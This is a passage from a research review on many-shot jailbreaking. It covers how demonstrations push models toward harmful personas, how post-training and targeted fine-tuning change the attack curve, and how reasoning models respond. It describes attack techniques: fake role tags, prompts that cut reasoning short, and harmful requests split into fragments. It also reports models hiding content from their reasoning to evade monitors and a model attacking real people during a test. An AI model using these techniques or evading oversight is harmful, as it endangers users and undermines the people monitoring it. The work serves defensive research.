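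The number of examples a model needs before it adopts a character depends on how quickly it identifies whom the facts describe and how readily it speaks as that person. Naming the character removes the first factor. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed as examples were added, and even with a system prompt naming the character, its depth score was only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. Failure to recognise the character therefore can't explain its resistance. Experiments with harmless facts should include a condition that names the character, to separate the two factors.

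### Descriptions and demonstrations

In both sets of results above, a system prompt describing a well-known character works better than demonstrations of the character answering. The effect of a description may also last longer. In simulated stories, *ANIMASK* (2026) found that models given an explicit description of their character stayed consistent with it throughout. Models without one inferred the character from earlier scenes, and their portrayal drifted as the transcript grew.

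Descriptions of ordinary people do much worse. Binz and colleagues found that participant details improved predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Base models benefited no more than instruction-tuned ones, and the details didn't help even in developmental studies, where age is known to affect behaviour.

The format of the participants' details can't explain the failure, because they were written as first-person interview answers, much like the facts about Hitler. But the facts about Hitler together identify one man whose opinions are extensively documented, while a participant's age, nationality and education fit a great many people. The transcripts also include the participant's own earlier choices, which directly demonstrate how the participant behaves, so a description may add little.

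Richer descriptions might do better. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, a 2026 paper on simulated participants, cites work by Kang and colleagues in which longer life stories tied a model more closely to a persona and improved its accuracy on a test of social attitudes. A life story is a reasonable guide to someone's attitudes but a poor guide to the kind of response Binz and colleagues were trying to predict, such as which key someone will press when asked whether "seaplane" is a word.

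## What instruction tuning and safety training do to the curve

A curve from one finished model can't show how much of its shape comes from post-training. For that, someone has to measure the curve at several points during training. Anil and colleagues did this with Claude models. As post-training went on, harmful answers became less likely at every number of demonstrations, but adding demonstrations kept making them more likely at about the same rate. In the fitted power law, the intercept rose, and neither the exponent nor the floor changed noticeably. (The caption of their plots has the intercept falling. The text and the curves show it rising, so the caption probably means the probability of a harmful answer.)

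This was ordinary training on conversations, without examples of the attack. Anil and colleagues measured the insults during supervised fine-tuning, and both the insults and the deceptive requests during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems to have moved the curve further than supervised fine-tuning did. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the insulting answers runs from about 100 to 120 in the plot for supervised fine-tuning and from about 100 to 160 in the plot for reinforcement learning.

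More training of the same kind would therefore only increase the number of examples the attack needs. Anil and colleagues think that may be enough for a product with a short context window, unless the attacker adds another jailbreak, which lowers the intercept again.

The earliest checkpoint in the plots is a tenth of the way through supervised fine-tuning and a fifth of the way through reinforcement learning. If the exponent changed a lot between the base model and that first checkpoint, the curves wouldn't show it.

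Parallel lines on logarithmic axes also mean that training raised the NLL by the same proportion at every number of demonstrations, rather than by a fixed amount. Suppose the NLL of an insult falls from 120 with one demonstration to 101 with 32, an exponent of 0.05. If training multiplies the NLL by 1.25, it falls from 150 to 126 and the exponent stays at 0.05. If training adds 30 instead, it falls from 150 to 131, and a straight-line fit gives an exponent of 0.039. The two curves end only 5 apart, so they are hard to tell apart on plots like these, even though they would have different causes.

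### Overall confidence

A general increase in confidence would multiply the NLL. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on its most likely words, which raises the NLL of any other text, harmful or not. Researchers can imitate or undo this effect by changing the softmax temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly.

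For a choice between two one-word answers, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. In the belief-dynamics model, this doubles both the prior log-odds b and the evidence strength γ, and does not change the crossover point. Of the two models compared earlier, one has twice the b and γ of the other, and both cross over at 36 demonstrations. While the answer is still unlikely, its NLL is roughly minus the log-odds, so the more confident model has twice the NLL at each number of demonstrations. A power law fitted to that part of the curve would have a higher intercept and the same exponent, as in the Claude experiments, even though the change was not specific to the character.

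Anil and colleagues therefore recomputed Claude 2.0's NLL on the insults at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. It was lowest at 1.3, but the improvement was small compared with the rise during reinforcement learning, so confidence explains only a small part of that rise. The check is a little crude because the same temperature applies to every token. If reinforcement learning had sharpened the model's predictions mainly for the first few words of a reply, no single temperature could undo that.

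Confidence seems to matter more in some other models. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks that require adapting to examples in the prompt. In one task, the model predicts a person's answers to the World Values Survey from up to about twenty of that person's other answers.

| Model | NLL, base | NLL, instruction-tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned |
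|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 39.4% |

In Gemma and Qwen, instruction tuning more than doubled the NLL but barely lowered accuracy, because the tuned models gave far too little probability to the right answer when they picked another. Sorensen and colleagues also found that these two models' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well after tuning in all ten comparisons. Llama's NLL hardly rose, yet its accuracy fell the most. Ranking the three models by their rise in NLL would therefore show Llama as the least damaged, which is the wrong order if what matters is how well a model adapts to a person.

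Anil and colleagues' temperature check therefore holds for Claude 2.0 and shouldn't be taken as a general result. The check is easy to repeat because the raw scores are already available, and comparing the intercepts of a base model and its instruction-tuned version means little without it.

### Better at some tasks, worse at others

Sorensen and colleagues report that, across all tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On free-text answers, it worsened the negative log-likelihood in 117 of 144 comparisons and improved it in two. They tried three prompt formats for each instruction-tuned model and kept the best, so an unsuitable template is unlikely to explain the losses.

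In the same experiment on eight tests of general ability, accuracy instead rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in only 2. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish between examples that draw out an ability the model already has and examples that have to override what it would otherwise predict. Instruction tuning appears to impair only the use of the second kind. They suggest that it may create strong priors that examples can't easily overcome, but they did not test this. Their figures are averages over all numbers of examples, so they don't show whether the tuned models started from a lower prior or learned more slowly from the examples.

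A base model doesn't always learn faster from examples than its instruction-tuned version. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) gave both versions of Llama 3.1 8B identical prompts for Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions by topic. The base model was close to guessing with one to five examples per class and improved somewhat between 50 and 70. The instruction-tuned model did much better at both 50 and 70. If a study found that post-training slowed a model's learning of a narcissist's answers, it would need a harmless task like this one as a control, to show that the effect was related to the narcissistic character.

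The losses don't seem to be an unavoidable result of fine-tuning. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on sequences of many examples drawn from one source, such as one person's opinions, and scored the models on every example in turn. On multiple-choice tasks from held-out data sources, the fine-tuned models had a lower NLL than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### A fixed penalty

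Preference training has a mathematical form that predicts how the curve should move. Developers usually reward the model for preferred answers and penalise it for drifting from the model they started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the known solution to this trade-off. For any one prompt, the best possible model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The number β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. For a default answer and an answer that fits the target character, this means

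log-odds after = log-odds before − β·(r_default − r_target)

If the gap in reward doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, training subtracts a constant from the log-odds. In the belief-dynamics model, this lowers b and leaves γ and δ unchanged, so the crossover happens after more demonstrations.

The formula also implies that two harmful answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. Demonstrations that teach a model how harmful answers are usually worded should therefore work just as well after training. Wording makes up most of the NLL of a long answer, so most of the downward slope should remain even if the model is far less likely to comply. This may be the simplest explanation of why ordinary safety training did not change the slope.

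The prediction fits the Claude results only loosely. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds adds a constant to the NLL of an unlikely answer, which a fitted power law can only represent as a higher floor. Anil and colleagues found that the intercept rose and the floor did not change significantly. But with long answers and short ranges, a fit can easily attribute a rise in the floor, K, to the intercept, C. The solution also assumes that training covers the prompts in question and that the network can represent any distribution. Most preference training uses prompts with fewer than a hundred demonstrations, so its effect on longer prompts depends on how the network generalises.

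### Priors and knowledge

Arora and colleagues tested more directly whether post-training changes only the prior. They had trained their small networks on text from five hidden Markov models, and they now fine-tuned them on text from just one. The other four models stand in for behaviour that a developer wants to suppress. The researchers then fitted the Bayesian scaling law to the new curves.

With supervised fine-tuning, the fitted prior stayed the same at first, then shifted abruptly to the favoured process. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning data for this shift. The probability that a network gave to a process's typical text, once it had identified the process, changed after about the same amount of data in networks of every size. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly changed the prior.

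Direct preference optimization (DPO) did more damage. Arora and colleagues used text from the favoured process as the preferred answer and text from the other four as the rejected one. This made the networks worse at modelling all five processes, including the favoured one. That is a known weakness of DPO, which rewards a wide gap in likelihood between the two answers but doesn't require the preferred answer to become more likely.

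The formulas fitted less well after training. The typical error of the Bayesian law was 2.8% on the original networks, 7.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5% after DPO, and the errors of the other formulas grew about as much. Comparing parameters before and after training assumes that the same formula describes both curves. Since it fitted the later curve considerably worse in these experiments, part of an apparent change in the prior could come from fitting the formula to a curve of a different shape.

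#### Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues also compared one real base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its instruction-tuned version, using two reasoning tests, three sets of personality questions and many-shot prompts made from HarmBench. The instruction-tuned model had lower priors on HarmBench and on all three kinds of undesirable personality. Given enough demonstrations, the fitted probability of the target behaviour still approached 1 in both models. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior but leaves knowledge of the behaviour intact.

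This comparison covers one pair of models and concerns their priors in the Bayesian law, so it doesn't show whether they would have the same exponent in a power law. The eventual near-certainty is partly built into the two-character model. The odds of the target character grow without limit in that model, so any such fit ends near 100% if the curve continues far enough. A separate parameter sets the level at which the answers themselves plateau. The instruction-tuned model did worse on HarmBench with demonstrations than the base model did, so this level could also have fallen.

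Elsewhere, the instruction-tuned model generally did better with demonstrations than the base model, which got worse in long prompts. A drop in the prior can't produce this advantage. Some of the advantage may come from the chat format, which the instruction-tuned model was trained on. The pattern also resembles one that Wolf and colleagues conjectured, in which post-training makes a bad character less likely at first but easier to recognise from its sentences.

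### When instructions stop working

Dierking and colleagues found signs that heavy post-training changes more than a prior. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each run trained a model to favour one side of one of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism, with separate runs for the two sides. They tested checkpoints throughout training and steered the models with an explicit instruction to answer from one side, rather than with demonstrations as in the many-shot studies.

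Under supervised fine-tuning, the models came to choose the favoured side by default on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. At first they could still answer from the other side when told to, but with more training they increasingly gave the favoured answer whatever the instruction was. They also became less able to switch sides when told to under DPO and reinforcement learning, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model made this worse.

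A lower prior alone could explain this if it were too low for even a direct instruction to outweigh. To check, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view, without asking them to adopt it. A model that has only become less likely to speak as a collectivist should still be able to identify the collectivist answer. But when a model no longer followed the instruction on a question, it usually failed to identify the answer too.

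This failure may reflect habit rather than lost knowledge, because the test used the same two-option format as the training. A model trained to pick the individualist option could keep picking it even if it understood both views. Two other results support this explanation. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for that side in their own words, at least until training went further. Fine-tuning a model only to identify the answers also restored much of its ability to follow the instruction, while leaving its default mostly unchanged. Since the ability came back so easily, the knowledge was probably still there.

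Dierking and colleagues point out that this training is harsher than what a commercial model goes through, because it pushes in a single direction. But it shows how a study that compared only the first and last checkpoints could go wrong. Early in training, the default had moved but the model was still easy to steer. Much later, steering failed, though the default had hardly changed since. A single number for how far post-training has narrowed the model would have to combine two changes that happened at different times.

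### Training against the attack

Ordinary safety training contains few prompts that look like a many-shot attack, so developers might hope to flatten the curve by adding some. Anil and colleagues built a data set of prompts with one to ten demonstrations each. The demonstrations paired harmless or harmful questions with harmless or harmful answers, in every combination. The final question could also be harmless or harmful, but the final answer was always harmless. They fine-tuned a model on up to about a billion tokens and tested it with as many as 30 demonstrations.

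The harmful answers became less likely without demonstrations, and the intercept rose. The exponent stayed about the same.

Anil and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet had any. They replaced the usual safety prompts with attacks containing up to ten demonstrations and used a preference model to penalise harmful replies. Again the intercept rose and the exponent did not fall. Changing the share of attack prompts, up to half of the mix, made no qualitative difference. This result follows from the fixed-penalty argument, provided the preference model gives a harmful reply the same penalty after one demonstration as after ten.

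### A flatter slope in Llama

Nina Panickssery, who had worked on the original study, and Christopher Ackerman got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including attacks with 8 to 65 insults or 8 to 49 harmful answers. In each attack, the final reply broke the pattern by refusing, or by answering without an insult. The other examples were normal conversations and some number sequences for the model to continue. Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags for the invented conversation. The other half put the conversation inside a single user message with made-up tags, like an attack on a service that strips the real tags from user messages.

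After fine-tuning, the NLL of the bad answers fell much less steeply on all four test sets, and often didn't fall at all. Two of the test sets came from sources outside the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery also had two language models judge the replies to the longest attacks, which contained 48 demonstrations, or 28 in the third set of harmful requests. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference.

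| Test set | Tags in the attack | Before fine-tuning | After | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | real | 56% | 98% | 42 (32 to 52) |
| Harmful requests 1 | made-up | 99% | 98% | −1 (−4 to 2) |
| Harmful requests 2 | real | 71% | 99% | 28 (19 to 37) |
| Harmful requests 3 | real | 79% | 96% | 17 (8 to 26) |
| Insults | real | 4% | 100% | 96 (92 to 100) |
| Insults | made-up | 27% | 99% | 72 (63 to 81) |

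Anil and colleagues had feared that a defence strong enough to flatten the curve would also damage in-context learning in general. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a task that can only be learned from examples, labelling the digits in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original with up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In long, friendly conversations, however, both judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. One artificial task is a limited test, but it is direct evidence that training can flatten the curve for bad answers without flattening it for something else.

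The flattening isn't complete. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks with the first set of harmful requests begin to succeed when the NLL drops to about 1.0. By extending the fine-tuned model's line, they expect it to reach that level at roughly 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times what this Llama model could read in their set-up, but a small part of what many current models can. The original model gave a few harmful answers with just four demonstrations, so the defence greatly delayed them on this test set, though it is unknown whether the line stays straight for that long.

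### Why the two results differ

The two papers define the slope differently. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line to the NLL itself, apparently against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so their slope is how much the NLL falls with each doubling, not an exponent. Their NLL of 1.0 for an answer of several sentences must be an average per token, whereas Anil and colleagues summed over tokens. Neither difference can explain the disagreement, because a flat line is flat in any units, and because the NLL falls more with each doubling if C rises while α stays the same. The Claude results would therefore have looked steeper after training if plotted on Ackerman and Panickssery's axes.

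The difference in the amount of training would predict the opposite result. Four thousand prompts of at most 8,192 tokens each total less than 33 million tokens, about a thirtieth of what Anil and colleagues used in their longest supervised run.

Model size might matter. Arora and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the priors of small networks sooner than those of larger ones, and Anil and colleagues found smaller exponents in smaller models, which leaves less slope for training to remove. But the original Llama insulted the user in 96% of replies after 48 demonstrations, so it was not slow to learn from examples. Settling the question would require giving a larger model the same training.

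Ackerman and Panickssery note that a short context window can hide what happens with hundreds of demonstrations. But the short window can't explain why their curves were flat up to 48 demonstrations while Anil and colleagues' curves kept falling up to 30.

The number of demonstrations in the training prompts is a better candidate explanation. Supervised fine-tuning changes a model most on prompts it would otherwise answer wrongly. Claude 2.0 almost never complied with a harmful request after eight demonstrations. If Anil and colleagues started from a similarly resistant model, their training prompts, which had ten or fewer demonstrations, would have produced few mistakes to correct, and training would not have corrected long prompts more than short ones. Llama's training prompts reached lengths at which it went wrong on 44% of harmful requests and nearly all insults. Correcting those mistakes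 would raise the curve most at the longest prompts, which would flatten it. The tests on Llama also stayed almost entirely within the lengths used in training.

Anil and colleagues describe a shift of the whole curve for Claude. If the preceding explanation were complete, the curves should instead have become flat up to ten demonstrations and then started to fall.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the examples with made-up tags, and report that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Attacks in many formats may teach a model to disregard a pattern of bad answers wherever it occurs, while attacks in one format may teach it something narrower. The starting models also differed, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already completed its safety training and the Claude model in the reinforcement-learning experiment had not. The two papers differ in so many ways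 that the cause remains a guess. Training one model with short and long attacks, each with and without made-up tags, would narrow down the cause considerably.

### Removing the role tags

Even before fine-tuning, made-up tags protected Llama. The NLL fell significantly less steeply than with real tags, and the judges rated at least 99% of the replies to all three sets of harmful requests as appropriate. In the Claude experiments, however, altered tags shifted the intercept but did not change the slope, and they seemed to help the attacker.

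Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model has trouble working out who is speaking when the tags are unfamiliar. Larger models may not have this trouble, given how quickly "banana" and "orange" came to stand for the user and the assistant inside a Claude model. But this trouble can't be the whole reason, because at least half of Llama's replies in the insult test were still rude with the same kind of tags, which shows that it could follow an easy pattern.

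The position of the tags probably matters too. In the Llama attacks, the invented conversation sits inside the user's message as a pasted document, and the model's reply begins after a genuine assistant tag. That tag is a reminder of the default character immediately before the answer. Anil and colleagues appear to have changed the tags throughout, so their prompts had no such reminder, and the demonstrations were the model's own past turns in an odd notation. A service that strips the tags from user input puts the attacker in the same position as in the Llama attacks, so the Llama result is more relevant to that defence.

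### What a flat slope means

After enough of Anil and colleagues' supervised training, harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless answers more likely, so the slope for those answers fell to zero. Anil and colleagues attribute this to the language model having already learned what harmless answers look like, so that the demonstrations gave it no new information. In the two-character model, a prior close to 1 gives the same result, because the answer's probability starts at its upper plateau and stays there.

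A zero slope can therefore mean either that the model already plays the character or that the demonstrations aren't working, at least not yet. The NLL is low in the first case and high in the second.

That second reading is riskier for one-word answers than for long harmful ones. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.00001, the probability of a narcissistic answer barely moved over the first sixteen demonstrations and then rose steeply, because the assistant's own occasional "yes" hid the growing odds of the narcissist. The default assistant would almost never write a long harmful answer, so the NLL of such an answer should begin to fall as soon as the evidence starts to accumulate. The flat curves for Llama's harmful answers are thus better evidence of a real change than a success rate of zero would be.

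Ackerman and Panickssery also tried training the model to predict the bad answers inside the attack as well as the good reply at the end. They hoped the model would learn to tell the invented assistant from the real one. The slopes became even flatter, and the judges found no problems with the replies. But they abandoned this variant because training a model to predict harmful answers may teach it to give them.

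### The stages of one model

None of these experiments follows a single exponent from a base model through each stage of post-training, though the released Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow it. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), a paper on steering models through their internal activations, used those checkpoints to score how well its method could steer the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage. On the Instruct branch, the score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end of post-training.

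The paper suggests that post-training narrows the model's internal representations and that safety training adds filters against changes of persona. The best score in the experiment was only 6.4, which is too low to support that explanation. The base model, the broadest in the series, looks the hardest to steer on this measure. It scored zero, possibly because it couldn't follow the test's instructions. Demonstrations avoid this problem because a base model can continue a pattern of questions and answers without following instructions.

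## Reasoning models

A reasoning model makes the measurement harder because it writes a text of its own between the final question and the answer. The same prompt can produce a text that settles on playing a narcissist and, on the next try, one that settles on remaining the assistant. For a prompt x, the probability of an answer a is therefore a sum over every reasoning text r that the model might write:

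p(a|x) = Σ p(r|x)·p(a|x,r)

Here p(r|x) is the probability of one particular reasoning text, and p(a|x,r) is the probability of the answer given that text. The sum covers far too many possible texts to compute exactly, so researchers have to let the model write a number of them, record the probability of the answer after each, and take the average. An ordinary instruction-tuned model doesn't require this, because a single run over the prompt gives the exact probability of a "yes".

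### Estimating the probability by sampling

Suppose that 1% of the reasoning texts settle on the narcissist, and that the model then answers "yes" with probability 0.9. After the other texts, it answers "yes" with probability 0.0001. The true probability of "yes" is about 0.009, a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 4.7. A researcher who samples twenty texts has an 82% chance of getting none that settle on the narcissist, and would in that case report an NLL of 9.2.

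More samples solve that problem only if the researcher averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Computing the NLL after each text and then averaging gives 9.1 in this example, however many texts the model writes.

The reasoning usually settles a one-word answer before it ends, so p(a|x,r) is often close to 0 or 1. Averaging these values is much like counting successes, so the NLL can no longer be used to detect changes when successes are too rare to count. Estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 samples. For long answers, the reasoning may also contain a draft of the reply, which makes any other wording, including the researcher's reference answer, very unlikely.

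Examples in a prompt usually contain only a question and an answer, so they don't show how the character would reason. They can still change the reasoning the model is likely to write, or the answer it gives after a particular piece of reasoning. A hundred examples with immediate answers might also make the model reason less.

One way to avoid sampling is to force an immediate answer. *The Cost of Thinking* describes Qwen3 models, which let the user switch off the reasoning without changing the weights. The probability is then exact again, but it is conditional on an empty reasoning text, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would have led the model to adopt or drop the character.

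Reasoning seems able to either raise or lower a model's risk of being jailbroken. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against four kinds of jailbreak and reported a higher risk with reasoning switched on. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found the opposite for a much larger model. 97% of its multi-turn attacks succeeded against Kimi K2, compared with 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking. The Thinking version is a separate release with different weights, so its extra training may account for some of the drop. Neither paper's comparison varied the number of examples in the prompt.

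### A ceiling on the success rate

Suppose the model remarks on the pattern in the demonstrations and decides not to continue it in half of its reasoning texts, and it always sticks to that decision. The success rate then can't exceed 50%, however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

The table applies this to the earlier power law for a single question, with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. In the last column, the share of texts in which the model declines is n/(n + 64), where n is the number of demonstrations. This share grows with n because a longer pattern is easier to spot.

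| Demonstrations | No text declines | Half decline | Declining share grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 4 | 14% | 7% | 13% |
| 16 | 37% | 18% | 29% |
| 64 | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| 256 | 78% | 39% | 16% |

Halving a probability adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its NLL, so the "half decline" column follows the same power law with a floor K of 0.69. A straight-line fit on log-log axes understates the exponent when it ignores a floor. Here it gives 0.29 instead of 0.5 between 1 and 256 demonstrations, even though the texts that don't decline respond exactly as before.

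In the last column, the success rate rises and then falls. The power law cannot fit this pattern with any positive exponent. Results from a test that stopped at 64 demonstrations would look like the start of a plateau.

Running the same prompts with reasoning switched off would help show whether the reasoning causes the ceiling. If the ceiling remained, that would mean the model's immediate answers are limited too.

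A model's reasoning could also show which character it is playing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers, it sometimes mentioned other characters instead, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. Counting such mentions at each number of demonstrations could show whether the prompt changes the character in the model's reasoning or only the final answer. But even a model that recognises the pattern in the demonstrations may continue it as role-play instead of refusing.

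### Many-shot attacks on o1

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied both the length of a many-shot attack and the amount of reasoning. The models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker filled the space between the tags with examples of wrong answers, which were always 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

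The attack succeeded more often when the prompt contained more demonstration text. With the amount of text held fixed, the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. The models had not been trained to resist the attack.

More reasoning didn't always make the attack less effective. When the target was seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, worked at somewhat higher levels and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first had too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern, since it had to solve the problem and then multiply the answer by seven. The same could happen when a prompt's examples suggest a character that is hard to identify. A model with little time to reason might look resistant only because it hadn't yet worked out which character the examples suggested.

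On harmful requests, the many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time with the original wording and up to 25% when the researchers put the requests in the past tense, and more reasoning gave no clear protection. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous requests, where it is debatable whether an answer breaks the rules. They may be right, but the strong result then comes only from arithmetic, where the model had an explicit instruction to ignore the demonstrations. Obeying that instruction is different from staying in one character while the prompt supplies evidence for another.

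An attacker can also target the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues combined 64 demonstrations with a prompt designed to make the model think less. This worked well on o1-mini, whose reasoning became much shorter, and less well on o1-preview. In the sum, the added prompt shifts p(r|x) towards short reasoning texts, in which the model is less likely to notice the problem.

Their plots show success rates over a grid of attack lengths and reasoning levels, without a fitted curve. A reader can't tell from them whether the intercept is higher, the exponent is lower, or there is a ceiling.

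Zhang and colleagues found that two newer models that can reason, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also respond to demonstrations. With eight text demonstrations, GPT-5.4 gave prohibited answers 36% of the time when all eight were harmful and 12% when only two were, close to its rate of 11% with no demonstrations. But the experiment didn't compare different amounts of reasoning, so it provides little evidence about what the reasoning contributes.

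### Three open models

Berczi and colleagues repeated their test with harmless facts about Hitler on three open models. Llama 3.3 70B adopted the character soonest, Qwen3 Next 80B came second, and GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model, was the most resistant.

The three models come from different developers and differ in size, training data and chat format, so reasoning may not explain the difference in their results. Llama and GPT-4.1 also swapped places in the ranking when the character changed from Hitler to the Terminator, which makes a ranking on one character weak evidence even about these three models. GPT-OSS lets the user choose how much it reasons, and repeating the test at each setting would be easy and give a much better comparison.

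### Learning a rule from up to 512 examples

The best data on how a reasoning model responds across a wide range of example counts come from a harmless task. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making the plus sign mean multiplication or by adding a constant to every result, and the models had to infer the rule from worked examples. It used nine kinds of change and five test sets of 405 problems each. The table gives the share of correct answers for two reasoning models and a large instruction-tuned one.

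| Examples | GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| 8 | 73.7% | 61.5% | 40.9% |
| 64 | 83.8% | 64.3% | 46.9% |
| 512 | 87.7% | 65.3% | 51.3% |

The first row is close to 20% because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the problems. O'Brien and colleagues describe both reasoning models as levelling off at around 32 examples, although GPT-5 gained four points between 64 and 512 examples.

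The reasoning models got most of their improvement from very few examples. GPT-5 gained 54 points from the first eight and 14 from the next 504, while Qwen gained 21 and 10. We would expect this if a reasoning model works out the rule explicitly, because further examples add nothing once it has the rule. The average curve would then depend mainly on how many examples it takes to identify each rule. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the reasoning text is what helps, but they don't test this. The prompt asked all the models, including Qwen, to work step by step, so the gap isn't simply between reasoning and not reasoning. GPT-5 may also just be a better model.

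When a prompt has few examples, several rules can fit them, and a model that picks a valid rule other than the intended one gets no credit. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had another model turn each explanation into a short program and checked whether the program reproduced all the examples. Character experiments have the same ambiguity, and researchers could run a similar check if the model states its guess in its reasoning.

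GPT-5's training gave it no reason to refuse to do odd arithmetic, so a reasoning model might level off at a different point when the examples show a harmful character.

### Harm that the model has to infer

A reasoning model may identify a harmful purpose and still fail to refuse. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole request. They scattered the fragments through a long text and asked the model, in neutral words, to combine the information. They tested fifteen models, including both reasoning and standard ones.

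When the harmful request appeared whole in a 64,000-token text, the models avoided a fully harmful answer 95% of the time on average. When they had to assemble the request from fragments, they avoided one 40% to 45% of the time, depending on how the fragments fitted together. The models could reconstruct harmless requests from similar fragments with high accuracy, so difficulty in finding the pieces doesn't explain the gap. More reasoning effort led to more refusals but didn't eliminate the harmful answers.

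Fu and colleagues didn't vary the number of demonstrations, so their results don't show how behavior changes with that number. But the results bear on the worked example's assumption that a model will decline a pattern it notices. In an ordinary many-shot jailbreak, every harmful request is explicit, and a reasoning model has a good chance of noticing the pattern. Harmless biographical facts are closer to the fragments, because the model must first infer whom they describe and then judge whether to speak as that person. GPT-OSS 120B, the model that resisted the Hitler facts best, avoided fully harmful answers in only 37% to 44% of the assembled cases at 64,000 tokens. Its resistance to a short list of facts may not carry over to other kinds of inference.

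### The missing comparison

None of these studies fits one formula to the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning checkpoints of a single model. Sturgeon and colleagues included Qwen 3 8B, which can reason, in their work on historical characters, but reported adoption at each number of facts only for Llama. Many-shot tests are also hard to find in developers' system cards for reasoning models, though a card could include one under a broader heading such as jailbreak resistance. So there is no measured exponent for a reasoning model to compare with results from earlier training stages, and it is unknown whether reinforcement learning on reasoning changes the exponent, the intercept or neither.

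### Awareness of testing

A prompt with a hundred questions in the same format looks like a test, and a reasoning model's output may mention this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If that suspicion makes a model more careful, a low success rate in tests may not apply to ordinary use. Adding demonstrations could also strengthen the suspicion, and the curve would then combine the demonstrations' own effect with the effect of the growing suspicion.

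Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In a many-shot test, a model that suspects it is being evaluated might refuse to play the narcissist, or it might play him more freely because nothing seems to be at stake.

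The obvious check is to compare answers that follow a mention of testing with those that don't, but at a rate of 96%, only about four in every hundred samples would fall in the second group. Even those four might involve suspicion of a test, since a model can register something without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's findings, describes tests in which recent models could omit specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

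A better control would use demonstrations of a harmless character in the same format. If the model mentioned testing equally often with both characters but declined only the harmful one, the repetitive format alone couldn't explain the refusals. The comparison would still not account for any suspicion that the harmful content arouses, so some of the prompts should look like ordinary work, such as a long customer-service log.

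## Other things that change as the prompt grows

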